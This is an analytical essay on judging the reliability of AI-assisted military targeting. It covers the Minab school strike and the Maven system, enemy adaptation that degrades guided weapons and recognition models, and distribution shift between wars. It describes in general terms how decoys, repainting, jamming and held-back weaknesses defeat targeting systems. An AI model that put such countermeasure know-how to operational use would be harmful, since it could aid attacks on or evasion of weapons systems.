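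A British board of inquiry examined the loss of the Tornado in more detail. Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The board found the classification criteria too broad for the threat in Iraq. This fault is close to a model error. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked information from other units. The Tornado's own identification signal was probably not working. The crew had about a minute to decide and had learned to fire quickly and trust the system.

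Several things made this possible. Nobody disputed what the target was, because Britain knew which aircraft it had lost. The classification criteria were written rules that engineers could compare with the aircraft's flight path. The crew and the equipment were in friendly hands. Britain also investigated the deaths of its own people and published its findings, so the inquiry wasn't left solely to the military that fired the missile. Even so, the board listed contributing factors without apportioning blame among them.

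### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, American cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. The fullest public account of the cause is a Bloomberg investigation published in September, which rests on officials familiar with an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. According to the summary in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), the inquiry found outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

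Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In March the chair of a UN fact-finding mission on Iran put the toll at more than 168 (UN News, 2026). In April the county prosecutor in Minab lowered it from 168 to 156, including an unborn child (Airwars, 2026). The UN mission later counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and Airwars gives a range of 157 to 168 after identifying 157 victims by name. The lower figures are probably more accurate, since they rest on individual identification and an Iranian official had no obvious motive to reduce the count. State media may have mistaken an early total for the number of children.

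The UN mission also found reasonable grounds to regard the strike as the war crime of directing an attack at a civilian object, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs American operations in the Middle East as head of US Central Command, told Congress in May that the incident "correlated" with a US strike, but in the same answer described the location as an active Revolutionary Guard base.

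The weapon's part in the strike is the easiest to assess. The missiles appear to have gone where people aimed them. More than one struck the school, and several struck the compound next door. According to New York Times reporting that Airwars quotes, officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

The data error is also well supported. The school had once been part of the naval compound, and military records still labelled the site a Revolutionary Guard facility. But satellite images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school, according to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), which summarises another CNN report. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that a play area was visible by 2017, and an image from December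 2025 shows dozens of children in the yard. The school also had a website and an entry in a local business listing.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least one analyst flagged the changes in 2019 with a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the entry. The main database dates from the 1980s and depends on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

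This part of the failure had little to do with AI. The entry was wrong long before the war, and the correction was in a system that the people choosing targets did not use.

If CNN's sources are right, procedure failed as well. Before the war, analysts had to update thousands of records quickly. They started with moving targets and threats to American forces, and left fixed sites for later. The database displayed warnings that some entries were years old and needed checking, and only a senior officer could add a target with such a warning to a strike list. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for what two of the sources called "expediency".

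Central Command also had fewer people to object, because its team of civilian-harm specialists had shrunk from ten to one full-time employee, according to Harici. Bloomberg reported that no such specialist assessed the site before the strike, and linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. A full team might still have missed the mistake, since ten people could not have examined thousands of sites closely. But the school had its own website, so this error would have been one of the easier ones to find.

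The software was the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for planning strikes. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. Bloomberg's sources gave a partial answer six months later, saying that Maven included the site among those it recommended for the first day, that it cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. The last point describes an error of reliance, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the outdated entry because it depends on unnamed people's judgment of how colleagues were thinking.

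### "The AI failed"

On one reading, Maven failed because it was supposed to combine many sources and recommend suitable military targets, and it recommended a school. Supporters of this reading can point out that much of the contrary evidence was public and that software can compare satellite images. They can also cite The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir later changed the system so that it could re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. If engineers could add those checks within months, the Pentagon could probably have had them before the war.

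That is a strong criticism of the system's design and of the decision to use it in that state, but it is weaker evidence that a model made a mistake. "Recommended" could mean that a model analyzed the evidence about the site and rated it important, or that the software retrieved every entry with a certain label and sorted the results, as a spreadsheet would. The published accounts don't establish which Maven did.

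Reports also disagree about the role of Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic and used inside Maven. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Maven and Claude together suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive role in selecting targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. All three could be true, because a model might help rank or summarise 1,000 existing entries without judging whether any of them was still a military site.

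### "The AI worked on bad data and people failed"

Within three weeks of the strike, Albergotti (2026) presented the opposite view in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing former military officials who blame the people who compile target lists. Central Command maintains a list of fixed sites like the Minab compound over many years, and reviewers look at them again in the last day or two before a strike. If a reviewer notices something odd, computer vision software can compare old and new images for changes, but it is unclear whether anyone requested this for Minab. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make the same error, because even an internet search could have revealed the school.

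Much of this has held up. The outdated entry, the unconnected 2019 note and the bypassed warnings all point to failures by people and institutions. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's founding director, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. In late November, former officials were still telling O'Connor (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) that such systems had largely performed as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

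But "performed as programmed" is a low standard. It means only that the system functioned, and a system can function while recommending the wrong things. Albergotti's claim about what AI would have noticed is a guess about a different system from the one in use. His article appeared before Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, and it described AI as mostly a tool for finding unknown or moving targets.

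This reading also separates people's failures from the software, although the software may have contributed to them. If Maven turned hours of work into minutes, staff had less occasion to look at each site. Commanders could have used the saved time for checking, but they apparently chose to approve more targets, which the faster tool made possible.

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. EconoTimes notes that this was his own assessment. He is very likely right, and Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack. But his view doesn't favour either reading, because a person approves the strike in both. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a September congressional hearing warned that human approval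 may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. The experiment on automation bias supports their concern.

On present evidence, errors of data and procedure almost certainly contributed to the strike, and an error of reliance probably did. The public evidence neither shows nor rules out a model error. The second reading, that the AI worked and people failed, is therefore closer to the facts, but only the claim that people failed has good support, since nobody has published evidence that the AI worked.

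### Who could settle it

Three tests would help a lot in deciding between the readings. Investigators could give the same version of Maven the same data and see whether it recommends the school again. They could then correct the database entry and repeat the run. If the school drops off the list, the bad entry was decisive, but if it stays on, the model or its ranking rules were also at fault. They could also build the first day's list by the older manual method. If the school appears there too, the mistake could have happened without Maven, although Maven may still have reduced the chance that someone would catch it.

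| What investigators need to know | Record that would show it | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| How old the entry was, and who had noticed the changes | Edit history of the database and the 2019 note | Defense Intelligence Agency |
| What Maven received and what it produced | Logs of inputs and outputs, and the software version | Central Command and the Maven office, perhaps Palantir |
| Whether staff checked the recommendation | Screen records and interviews | Central Command |
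| Who bypassed the warnings, and why | Approval records for the strike list | Central Command |

The command whose decisions are in question probably holds most of this evidence. Cohen reports that an officer from outside Central Command led the inquiry and that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. But according to his sources, Central Command "locked down" what they learned, and only a handful of officers could see it. That kept the findings from other commanders still choosing targets in Iran.

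The military also skipped a routine step. Analysts completed the first two stages of battle damage assessment within a week, and these indicated that the United States had hit the school. The third stage, a full review of the intelligence that the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always carries out, had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US official told him that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the review and that the two could not run at the same time, though one of the sources disputed this. The review would not have assigned fault, but it could have given outsiders a second account to compare with the inquiry's.

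The investigating officer submitted a report in April, according to members of Congress. The official who spoke to Cohen said the later delay was because further work was needed, since the failures went back years. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections, a plan also covered in Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). By 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

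President Trump told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." That may be true of what individual officers were thinking, but it is much less plausible for the database entry, the warnings or Maven's output, which should all have left electronic records. Investigators at Minab have more steps to trace and more complicated software to examine than in the Patriot cases, but the larger obstacle is access. In 2003 an ally that had lost airmen ran its own inquiry. Iran and the UN mission can establish who died at Minab, but they can't inspect Maven.

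### More AI as the remedy

Central Command responded partly by using more AI. Dozens of changes to Maven let it flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The command also added more public information to the targeting process and strengthened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still cannot correct the official database, so an outdated entry could remain there even after Maven flags it.

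These changes address the right problem, and an automatic comparison with a public map might well have identified the school. But the Minab strike tested the system as it was before these changes, and outsiders have no results for the new version.

A fair test would use old entries whose true status is known, including some sites that have become civilian, and would count false alarms as well as misses. Suppose a list has 2,000 sites, of which 20 are now civilian. A check that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest would flag 18 civilian sites and 198 military ones, so only one flag in twelve would be correct. Officers in a hurry might soon dismiss the flags, much as commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings about old data.

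The check would also fail to flag two civilian sites. Before the change, a careful officer might have looked at those two because nobody had checked them, but afterwards might take the absence of a flag as proof that the software had classified them as military. Central Command would have to test the officers and the software together to learn whether that happens.

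## How long does a result hold when the enemy adapts?

Central Command's changes to Maven made older evidence about the system less useful. Evidence can also go out of date when only the enemy changes. An army that loses vehicles to a new drone will try to find out how the drone works, and then hide its vehicles, jam the drone or shoot it down, which lowers the drone's success rate.

Weather and wear also lower a weapon's success rate, but they don't change in response to it. An analyst with a few years of weather records can estimate how many foggy days to expect and adjust the rate. An enemy does respond to a weapon's success, because the more damage the weapon does, the more the enemy gains by stopping it. A high success rate can therefore help cause a low one later, while a mediocre weapon may keep its rate for years because nobody bothers to counter it.

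### Data that react to the model

Engineers usually train a model on past data and assume that future data will be similar. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when people change the data by acting on a model's predictions. In one example, a bank charges a higher interest rate to an applicant it considers risky, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

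In their notation, θ stands for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result from using the model. If a recognition model relies on the outline of a tank's turret, D(θ) includes tanks whose crews have covered their turrets in response. The researchers judge a model by its average error on D(θ), which they call its performative risk. Its error may be much lower on data from before anyone used it.

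The usual remedy is to collect new data, retrain the model, deploy it and repeat. The researchers prove that this process converges to a stable model if the measure of error is well behaved and the data change little enough when the model changes. Each round then reduces the distance to the stable model by at least a fixed factor. If that factor is one half, the distance after five rounds is at most about 3 percent of its starting value. A stable model is the best one for the data that result from deploying it, but it may still perform badly if the enemy has hidden nearly everything.

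If the reaction is too strong, retraining may never settle. To adapt one of the paper's examples, suppose software forecasts the probability that an enemy convoy will take the northern road, and the enemy always learns the forecast and does the opposite. The software forecasts 100 percent, so the convoy goes south. Engineers retrain it on that result and it forecasts 0 percent, so the next convoy goes north. Every forecast is completely wrong, while a constant forecast of 50 percent would have a quarter of the squared error.

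The theory fits war imperfectly because it assumes that the same model always gets the same response. But if an army withdraws a model and brings it back a year later, the enemy may still have the camouflage and training that defeated it. *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, mentions later work in which the response also depends on the previous state, which is closer to what happens in war.

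### Forty percent or fifteen?

Suppose a unit launches 100 drones a month with the same guidance module, and over six months 70, 60, 45, 30, 20 and 15 of them hit. The pooled hit rate is 40 percent (240 of 600), with a margin of error of only about 4 points, but the current rate is 15 percent. If the months had come in the opposite order, the pooled rate would still be 40 percent, but the current rate would be 70 percent.

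The last month alone gives the right figure, 15 percent, but with a margin of about 7 points either way. Adding older launches narrows the margin, but the enemy was less prepared then. The next table shows this trade-off, assuming that the monthly figures are the true rates. The typical error combines chance with the error from using old data.

| Months used | Estimate | Typical error, 100 launches a month | Typical error, 20 launches a month |
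|---|---|---|---|
| Last month | 15% | 3.6 points | 8.0 points |
| Last two | 17.5% | 3.7 points | 6.5 points |
| Last three | 22% | 7.1 points | 8.5 points |
| All six | 40% | 25 points | 25 points |

Adding a second month of data helps when there are 20 launches a month but not when there are 100, because with so few launches chance causes more error than the enemy's adaptation between the two months. Using all six months is a bad idea in both cases. How much history to use also depends on how fast the enemy is adapting, which the analyst has to estimate from the same launches.

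A decline also takes time to detect. With 100 launches a month, the fall from 70 to 60 percent in the second month could easily be chance. The fall to 45 percent in the third month is clearly too large to be chance, but by then the module has lost more than a third of its original hit rate.

A buyer needs to know how the module will perform after delivery, which is even harder to determine. A straight line through the six results predicts a hit rate of about minus 1 percent in the seventh month, which is impossible, so the decline has to slow down. But the data don't show whether the hit rate will level off at 15 percent or at 5, or whether an update will reverse the decline.

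### Excalibur's decline

The decline of Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers to its target by GPS, is one of the best documented in Ukraine. Though not an AI system, it is a useful example because people measured its performance before and after the enemy adapted. According to *Too Critical to Fail* (Patt, 2024), written testimony to Congress by a fellow of the Hudson Institute think tank, the shell hit its targets 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6 percent of the time six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. Patt credits these numbers to Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist at RUSI.

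The speed of the decline is less certain than its size. In his spoken testimony, Patt said the decline took "a matter of a few months", according to Defense One's *Another US precision-guided weapon falls prey to Russian electronic warfare, US says* (2024). His figures also differ on how long a radio lasts in Ukraine before Russian countermeasures force a change. His written testimony says about three months, but Defense One (2024) quotes him as saying about three weeks.

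The Washington Post obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments that show a similar decline for Excalibur shells. More than half hit their targets in early 2023, but the rate fell below 10 percent over the next several months. These figures come from direct observation of the strikes, but according to the assessments, crews fired far fewer shells later on and many went unobserved.

A small sample alone can't explain the fall. Even if the 6 percent came from only 3 hits in 50 shells, the true rate would probably be no higher than about 16 percent. The unobserved shells are a more serious problem, because some of them may have hit. The cause is also unclear. The assessments blame GPS jamming, but guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, including some that don't use GPS, and nobody explained why.

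Gunners had largely stopped using Excalibur even before the United States stopped supplying it, partly because it takes more preparation than an ordinary shell. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said of another failed weapon that soldiers in a fight for their lives will "try it three times and they'll just throw it aside". A weapon that works half the time will fail on all of its first three uses one time in eight, so soldiers will sometimes discard a useful one. When they give up on a weapon that really is failing, its record ends early, and its recorded success rate is higher than if they had kept firing.

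JDAM, a kit that turns ordinary bombs into GPS-guided ones, shows that a repair may not last either. Ukraine introduced it in February 2023, and jamming lowered its success rate within weeks. Improved equipment arrived in May, but Russian forces stepped up their countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate reached its low in July. Even so, it was above 60 percent for much of the year. An annual average would hide both declines and the repair between them.

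The assessments also report that nearly 90 percent of GBU-39 small-diameter bombs dropped from aircraft hit their targets. Ukraine first received those bombs in November 2023, and its military completed the assessments by April 2024, so this record covers six months at most. Ukrainian officials told the newspaper they expected weapons that were effective at the time to become much less effective within a year.

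### Decoys, camouflage and retraining

There seems to be no public month-by-month record like this for AI-guided drones, but there is good evidence that both sides are trying to defeat them. CSIS, a think tank, reports that decoys and camouflage confuse recognition software, so Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their models on new combat data. It also reports that such software can identify decoys that fool the human eye. Both could be true, since a model may recognise the decoys in its training data and then fail when the enemy builds a different kind.

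Engineers need examples of a new decoy before they can train a model to recognise it, and they may get those examples only after the decoy has fooled someone. The model is therefore likely to perform worst just after the enemy changes something, when there is also the least data on its performance. An average over the following months would include the model's recovery and so understate how badly it performed at first.

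Data can change for reasons unrelated to the model. Early in the full-scale invasion, Ukraine's Avengers team trained models on footage from fixed cameras along major roads where Russian equipment was moving. When Russian forces retreated from northern Ukraine, that footage became less useful, and the team had to start again with drone video. The recognition software did not cause the retreat, so better software would not have brought this change about sooner.

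A clearer response came after Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian airbases. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War says Russian forces put different coats of paint and tyres on their aircraft, which might confuse a drone that compares live images with stored ones. She gives no figure for how often this works. Even if it never does, it shows that Russian forces took the threat seriously enough to spend time and materials on it, an effect that a hit rate doesn't measure.

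The same article quotes an officer in Ukraine's drone forces as saying that, in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see. Merlin Hipp, the founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, was more optimistic, saying that his company's model identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty. In a demonstration, the software displayed a percentage above each vehicle. These percentages are the model's own scores, and a good decoy could receive a high one. To learn how often the model is right, someone would have to compare its scores with what the targets actually were, and repeat the comparison whenever the enemy changed its camouflage.

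More recent figures come from Ukraine's defence against long-range drones, though they cover air defence as a whole rather than one AI system. *Russia's New Jet Drones Are Four Times Harder to Stop* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) reports that Ukraine used to intercept more than 90 percent of Russia's propeller-driven attack drones, but only about 60 percent of the newer jet-powered ones. In late September, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) put the rate for jets at 55 percent. By December it was 77.4 percent, according to a figure from Ukraine's General Staff cited in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026).

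The share of Russian jet drones getting through roughly halved in a few months, from 40 to 45 percent to about 23 percent. Ukraine's overall interception rate could still have fallen, because Russia launched about 2,800 jet drones in August, up from 1,500 in July. For example, if Ukraine stops 90 percent of propeller drones and 60 percent of jets, and jets go from a tenth of the total to half, the overall rate drops from 87 to 75 percent even though the rate for each type stays the same.

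### The speed of repair

Makers of AI systems can reasonably reply that a decline matters much less if they can fix it quickly. Guided bombs show that performance can recover even when the enemy keeps jamming. Texty.org.ua's *Why Russian guided bombs are becoming more accurate* (2026) used satellite images to compare Russian strikes in two front-line areas. In 2025, the bombs hit treelines, where troops often shelter, 1.3 times as often as they would have by chance. In 2026, after Russia fitted antennas that resist jamming better, the figure was between about 2 and 3.5. Crews may have aimed at treelines more often, which would explain some of the increase, but the soldiers under attack also noticed better accuracy.

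If repairs matter this much, a combat record partly measures how quickly the maker updates the system. Suppose a guidance module hits 70 percent of the time in the first week after an update, and the enemy's response then lowers that rate by 10 percentage points a week until it reaches 10 percent. The module averages 65 percent with an update every two weeks, 55 percent with one every four weeks, and 36 percent with one every eight weeks. An army that bought the module because of its 65 percent average, but did not get the team that kept updating it, could end up with a much lower hit rate.

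Patt reports that Ukrainian units that could reprogram their own drones had about 50 percent efficiency, while those that relied on companies and longer supply chains struggled to reach 20 percent. He doesn't define efficiency. Units with their own programmers were probably better in other ways too, so faster updates may explain only part of the gap.

Some systems can be adapted much faster than others. The Zvook microphone network can adapt to a new drone in about a week. The American company Skydio, whose drones struggled with jamming in 2022, had a harder problem. Its older model operated on fixed radio frequencies, so a software update might never have been enough. Skydio's teams made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while developing a new drone that could resist jamming.

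Even a team that adapts quickly may run out of easy improvements. Kateryna Bondar, who studies Ukrainian military technology, said at a 2025 CSIS event that most of Ukraine's battlefield AI came from open-source technology and that the country's start-ups had reached a "glass ceiling". She thought a major advance would need much more investment in research. A team's record of quick repairs is therefore better evidence that it can fix familiar kinds of problem than that it can fix new ones.

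A buyer who wants to judge the organisation as well as the model should ask for a record of each decline, showing when crews first noticed the problem, when a fix reached most of them, and the success rate before and after. The maker should also test each update against older countermeasures, because a model retrained on this month's camouflage may be worse at recognising last month's, which the enemy still has in storage.

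### Why reliability-growth models break down

Engineers use reliability-growth models to estimate how fast a system's failure rate falls as a team finds and fixes faults. In a common version, the expected number of failures in the first t hours of testing is λt^β, where λ sets the scale and a β below 1 means that failures become rarer over time.

With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, a team expects 10 failures in the first 100 hours and 20 in the first 400. The average over the 400 hours is one failure every 20 hours. But the current rate is β times the average rate, so at hour 400 the system is failing once every 40 hours. If the trend continues, it will take 2,500 total hours of testing to reach one failure every 100 hours.

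This is more useful than a pooled average because it accounts for improvement. It works only if conditions stay the same, so that a fault the team has fixed stays fixed and hour 400 is about as demanding as hour 10. Butler and Finelli relied on a similar assumption when they extrapolated from the first few bugs in a program. An adapting enemy breaks this assumption by turning previously harmless features into faults. For example, a model's reliance on turrets to recognise tanks causes no problem until crews start covering them.

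If an analyst fitted the model to the six months of drone launches above, β would come out well above 1, and the software would appear to be getting worse although nobody had changed it. An analyst could also miss real changes to the software. If a hit rate stays at 50 percent for a year, the maker may have done nothing, or may have fixed ten weaknesses while the enemy found ten others. In the second case, the hit rate is more likely to fall if the maker goes out of business.

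Growth models can still be useful for failures the enemy doesn't cause, such as overheating boards, loose connectors and software crashes, though crews would have to record why each drone failed. The rate of loose connectors should remain valid for much longer than the rate of successful attacks.

### Expiry dates for evidence

One practical answer is to give each result an expiry date. If Excalibur's hit rate fell from 70 to 6 percent in six weeks at a steady proportional rate, it halved about every 12 days. If the decline took three months, it halved about every 26 days. Either way, a buyer who relied on a result from six months earlier would have been far too optimistic. But the expiry date for this shell can't be used to set one for a recognition model, and nobody can calculate an expiry date accurately until the decline has begun.

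Analysts can also give older results less weight. In the six-month example, halving the weight for each month of age gives an estimate of 22 percent. This is much closer to the current 15 percent than the pooled estimate of 40 percent is, but it is still too high because the decline was so fast.

It may be better for evidence to expire after specific events. A hit rate could lapse when the maker changes the tracking software, crews report a new countermeasure, or the enemy captures an intact module and can study it. An assurance case could list these events next to the claim so that anyone relying on it knows when to test again. The evidence might last for months in a quiet sector but only days after a capture.

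Some claims about a system should also stay valid longer than others. A finding that a module can track a truck at 500 metres in clear weather will probably hold longer than a figure for its overall hit rate, because the enemy has more ways to affect the hit rate. Evidence of a weakness stays valid until someone fixes the weakness. If a version of the software mistakes ambulances for military trucks, that version will still do so next year.

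### Weaknesses the enemy saves for later

An expiry date on a result offers little protection against an enemy who has found a weakness but hasn't used it yet. Using the weakness would reveal it, and the maker might then fix it within days. The enemy may prefer to wait for a major offensive, when disabling thousands of drones at once would matter most.

Militaries have held back countermeasures before. By 1942, Britain had developed foil strips that could flood German radar screens with false echoes. It waited more than a year to use them, largely for fear that Germany would copy them, and first dropped them over Hamburg in July 1943. Germany had developed similar strips and was also keeping them secret. Accurate figures on how well German radars had worked until that July would have given a German analyst no warning that Britain could disrupt them this way.

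No number of successful uses can rule out a weakness that the enemy could later exploit. The 3/n rule works only if future uses resemble past ones, and the enemy decides when they no longer do. The failures would also happen close together, which is much worse for an army than the same number spread over a year.

It is unclear how often armies find a weakness in a battlefield AI system and save it for later. An army that waits keeps losing soldiers to the system every day, and another unit may give the secret away. Much of Russia's counter-drone equipment comes from volunteers and start-ups, who would find it hard to agree to hold back a working countermeasure. Saving a weakness makes more sense against a system that its owner has rarely used so far.

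An army can have its own specialists attack the system to look for such weaknesses, though they may miss what the enemy has found. It can also use several guidance systems, as Ukraine does, so that one trick doesn't stop them all. But if many rely on the same open-source models, as Bondar's description suggests they might, a single weakness could affect a large share of them.

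## Do results from one war hold in another?

Moving a system to another war can lower its hit rate on the first day, whereas an enemy usually needs weeks or months to find a way of lowering it. The immediate drop comes from distribution shift, meaning that the new conditions differ from those in which people trained or measured the system. A buyer who expects to fight somewhere else has to allow for this drop when reading a record from the Ukrainian front.

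### Three ways a new war can differ

The inputs can change, which statisticians call covariate shift. The system may still have to recognize tanks, but in snow instead of sand, or from directly above instead of from the side. Recognition software learns patterns of pixels, so if nearly all the tanks in its training data stood on sand, it may have learned to use the sand to recognize them.

The mix of targets can also change, even if each target looks the same. Air Force Times reports that Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, says automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because they are still camouflaged. He says it suits large offensives where targets are not camouflaged. The same software could therefore have a poor record in a static war and a good one in a war of movement.

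The mix of military and civilian vehicles also affects how often software is right when it flags a vehicle as military, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose it flags 90 percent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 percent of civilian ones. On a front where half of 1,000 vehicles are military, it flags 450 military and 25 civilian vehicles, so its precision (the share of flags that are correct) is 95 percent. In a city where only 20 of 1,000 vehicles are military, it flags 18 military and 49 civilian vehicles, so its precision is 27 percent.

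Finally, the same appearance can come to mean something else, which is known as concept shift. Russia sends civilian cars into battle in Ukraine, as Kirichenko (2025), in *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Battlefield Operations?*, points out, and he asks whether Western models should learn to target such vehicles. A model trained on that front could reasonably learn that a car or pickup truck near the trenches is a military target. In the next war, the same truck on the same kind of road may belong to a family trying to get away. More pictures of trucks would not solve this problem, because the answer isn't in the picture. (The outdated database entry for the school at Minab was a similar error, since the building was still there but its use had changed.)

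### Recalculating a success rate

If the mix of conditions is the only thing that changes, an analyst can correct for it by reweighting, which means multiplying the success rate in each condition by that condition's share of the new war and adding the results.

Suppose a system succeeds 80 percent of the time in open ground and 30 percent of the time in woodland. In a war where 90 percent of its uses are in the open, its overall success rate is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30, or 75 percent. In a war where only 20 percent are in the open, the same system's rate is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30, or 40 percent.

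The ranking of two systems can also change. The next table adds a competing system that performs worse in open terrain but better among trees.

| | Open ground | Woodland | War fought 90% in the open | War fought 20% in the open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80% | 30% | 75% | 40% |
| System B | 60% | 50% | 59% | 52% |

An army in the first war would be right to prefer system A, but an ally that copied its choice for the second war would buy the worse system.

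Reweighting also makes the estimate less certain. If the old record has 1,000 launches, 900 in the open and 100 in woodland, the margin of error from chance is under 3 points for the 75 percent figure and about 7 points for the 40 percent figure. The second margin is wider because the 40 percent figure depends mostly on the 100 woodland launches.

The method works only if every condition in the new war also occurred in the old data. Suppose 20 percent of the new war takes place in the open, 30 percent in woodland, and half over water, where nobody has used system A. The half over land contributes 0.2 × 80 + 0.3 × 30, or 25 points. The half over water could contribute anything from 0 to 50, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 25 to 75 percent. More launches over land would not narrow this range, as with Manski's bounds for missing outcomes.

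A few launches over water would provide data on the condition missing from the old war's results. If the army flies 50 trials there and 30 succeed, the success rate over water is about 60 percent, give or take 14 points. The overall estimate becomes 55 percent, give or take 7 points. For this buyer, those 50 trials are more useful than any number of additional results from the old war, although trials without a real enemy may overstate the system's reliability.

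Reweighting also requires the success rate within each condition to be the same in both wars, which is harder to check. "Woodland" in eastern Ukraine often means a narrow line of trees between fields, which has little in common with a jungle. An analyst can divide the conditions more finely, but each category then contains fewer launches. Five yes-or-no conditions, such as woodland, snow, night, jamming and a thermal camera, make 32 combinations. With 1,000 launches, the average is about 31 per combination, and some combinations probably have none. If a truck indicates something different in the new war, reweighting gives the wrong answer however many launches there are.

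### Software that left the desert

The best public evidence on how well target recognition works in a new region comes from Project Maven. Its engineers first trained their models mostly on drone footage from the wars in the Middle East and nearby. Models with success rates of 70 percent in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the programme. Manson told The Wire China, an online magazine, that accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower and that the objects were different as well as the background. Browne and Bailey warned of this problem in 2025, after it had already happened.

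The models failed again when the United States began using them to help Ukraine in 2022. They could not recognise tanks or objects in snow, and they could not tell an intact tank from one without its turret, which made them useless for damage assessment. Manson says detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 percent.

The scores then began to recover. The Maven team collected more satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the models. Manson says in the podcast transcript *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that some of this happened overnight. By May, about three months after the invasion began, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine with Maven's help, and on its busiest day it passed on 267, according to Kraus. That number doesn't show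 how many of the targets were correct. A model retrained on tanks lined up on a road may have done worse once the tanks were hidden under trees.

None of these accounts defines accuracy or gives the number of images, so the percentages are only rough. But a drop from 70 to 30 percent is too large for loose definitions alone to explain, and the models failed in both new places.

According to the Kyiv Independent, figures Bloomberg published in 2024 show that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time and only 30 percent in snow. Air Force Times gives the lower figure as under 30 percent in adverse conditions such as bad weather. A commander who knew only the 60 percent figure would have greatly overestimated Maven's accuracy in a snowy Ukrainian winter.

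The comparison lacks a figure for soldiers looking at the same snowy images. If their accuracy fell to 40 percent, Maven would be only slightly worse, but if it stayed near 84 percent, Maven would be nearly useless by comparison. Manson says the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The team also argued that the comparison was unfair because software can search far more ground than analysts can and leave them to check the results. For example, analysts with time to search one area containing 100 tanks would find 84. Software that searched ten such areas would find 600 of the 1,000 tanks, though it would also raise ten times as many false alarms as it would in one area.

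These figures are at least two years old, and image recognition has improved since. The most recent accounts are about recognising ships at sea. In 2023 the Pentagon began collecting images of Chinese vessels on a large scale and training models on them. In the summer of 2025 the team showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that its software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Yet Manson said in 2026 that accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be", despite an enormous amount of data. A single drop of spray can interrupt tracking on a boat with only one camera. Manson gives no percentage, so her account doesn't show how much of the gap between theatres the new data have closed.

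### Confidently wrong

A 2021 US Air Force trial is a good reason not to count on a model to report low confidence when it is used in new conditions. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article from the news site Defense One, reports remarks about the trial by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official.

The experimental software performed well when the sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The software was then right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said, while its confidence was 90 percent.

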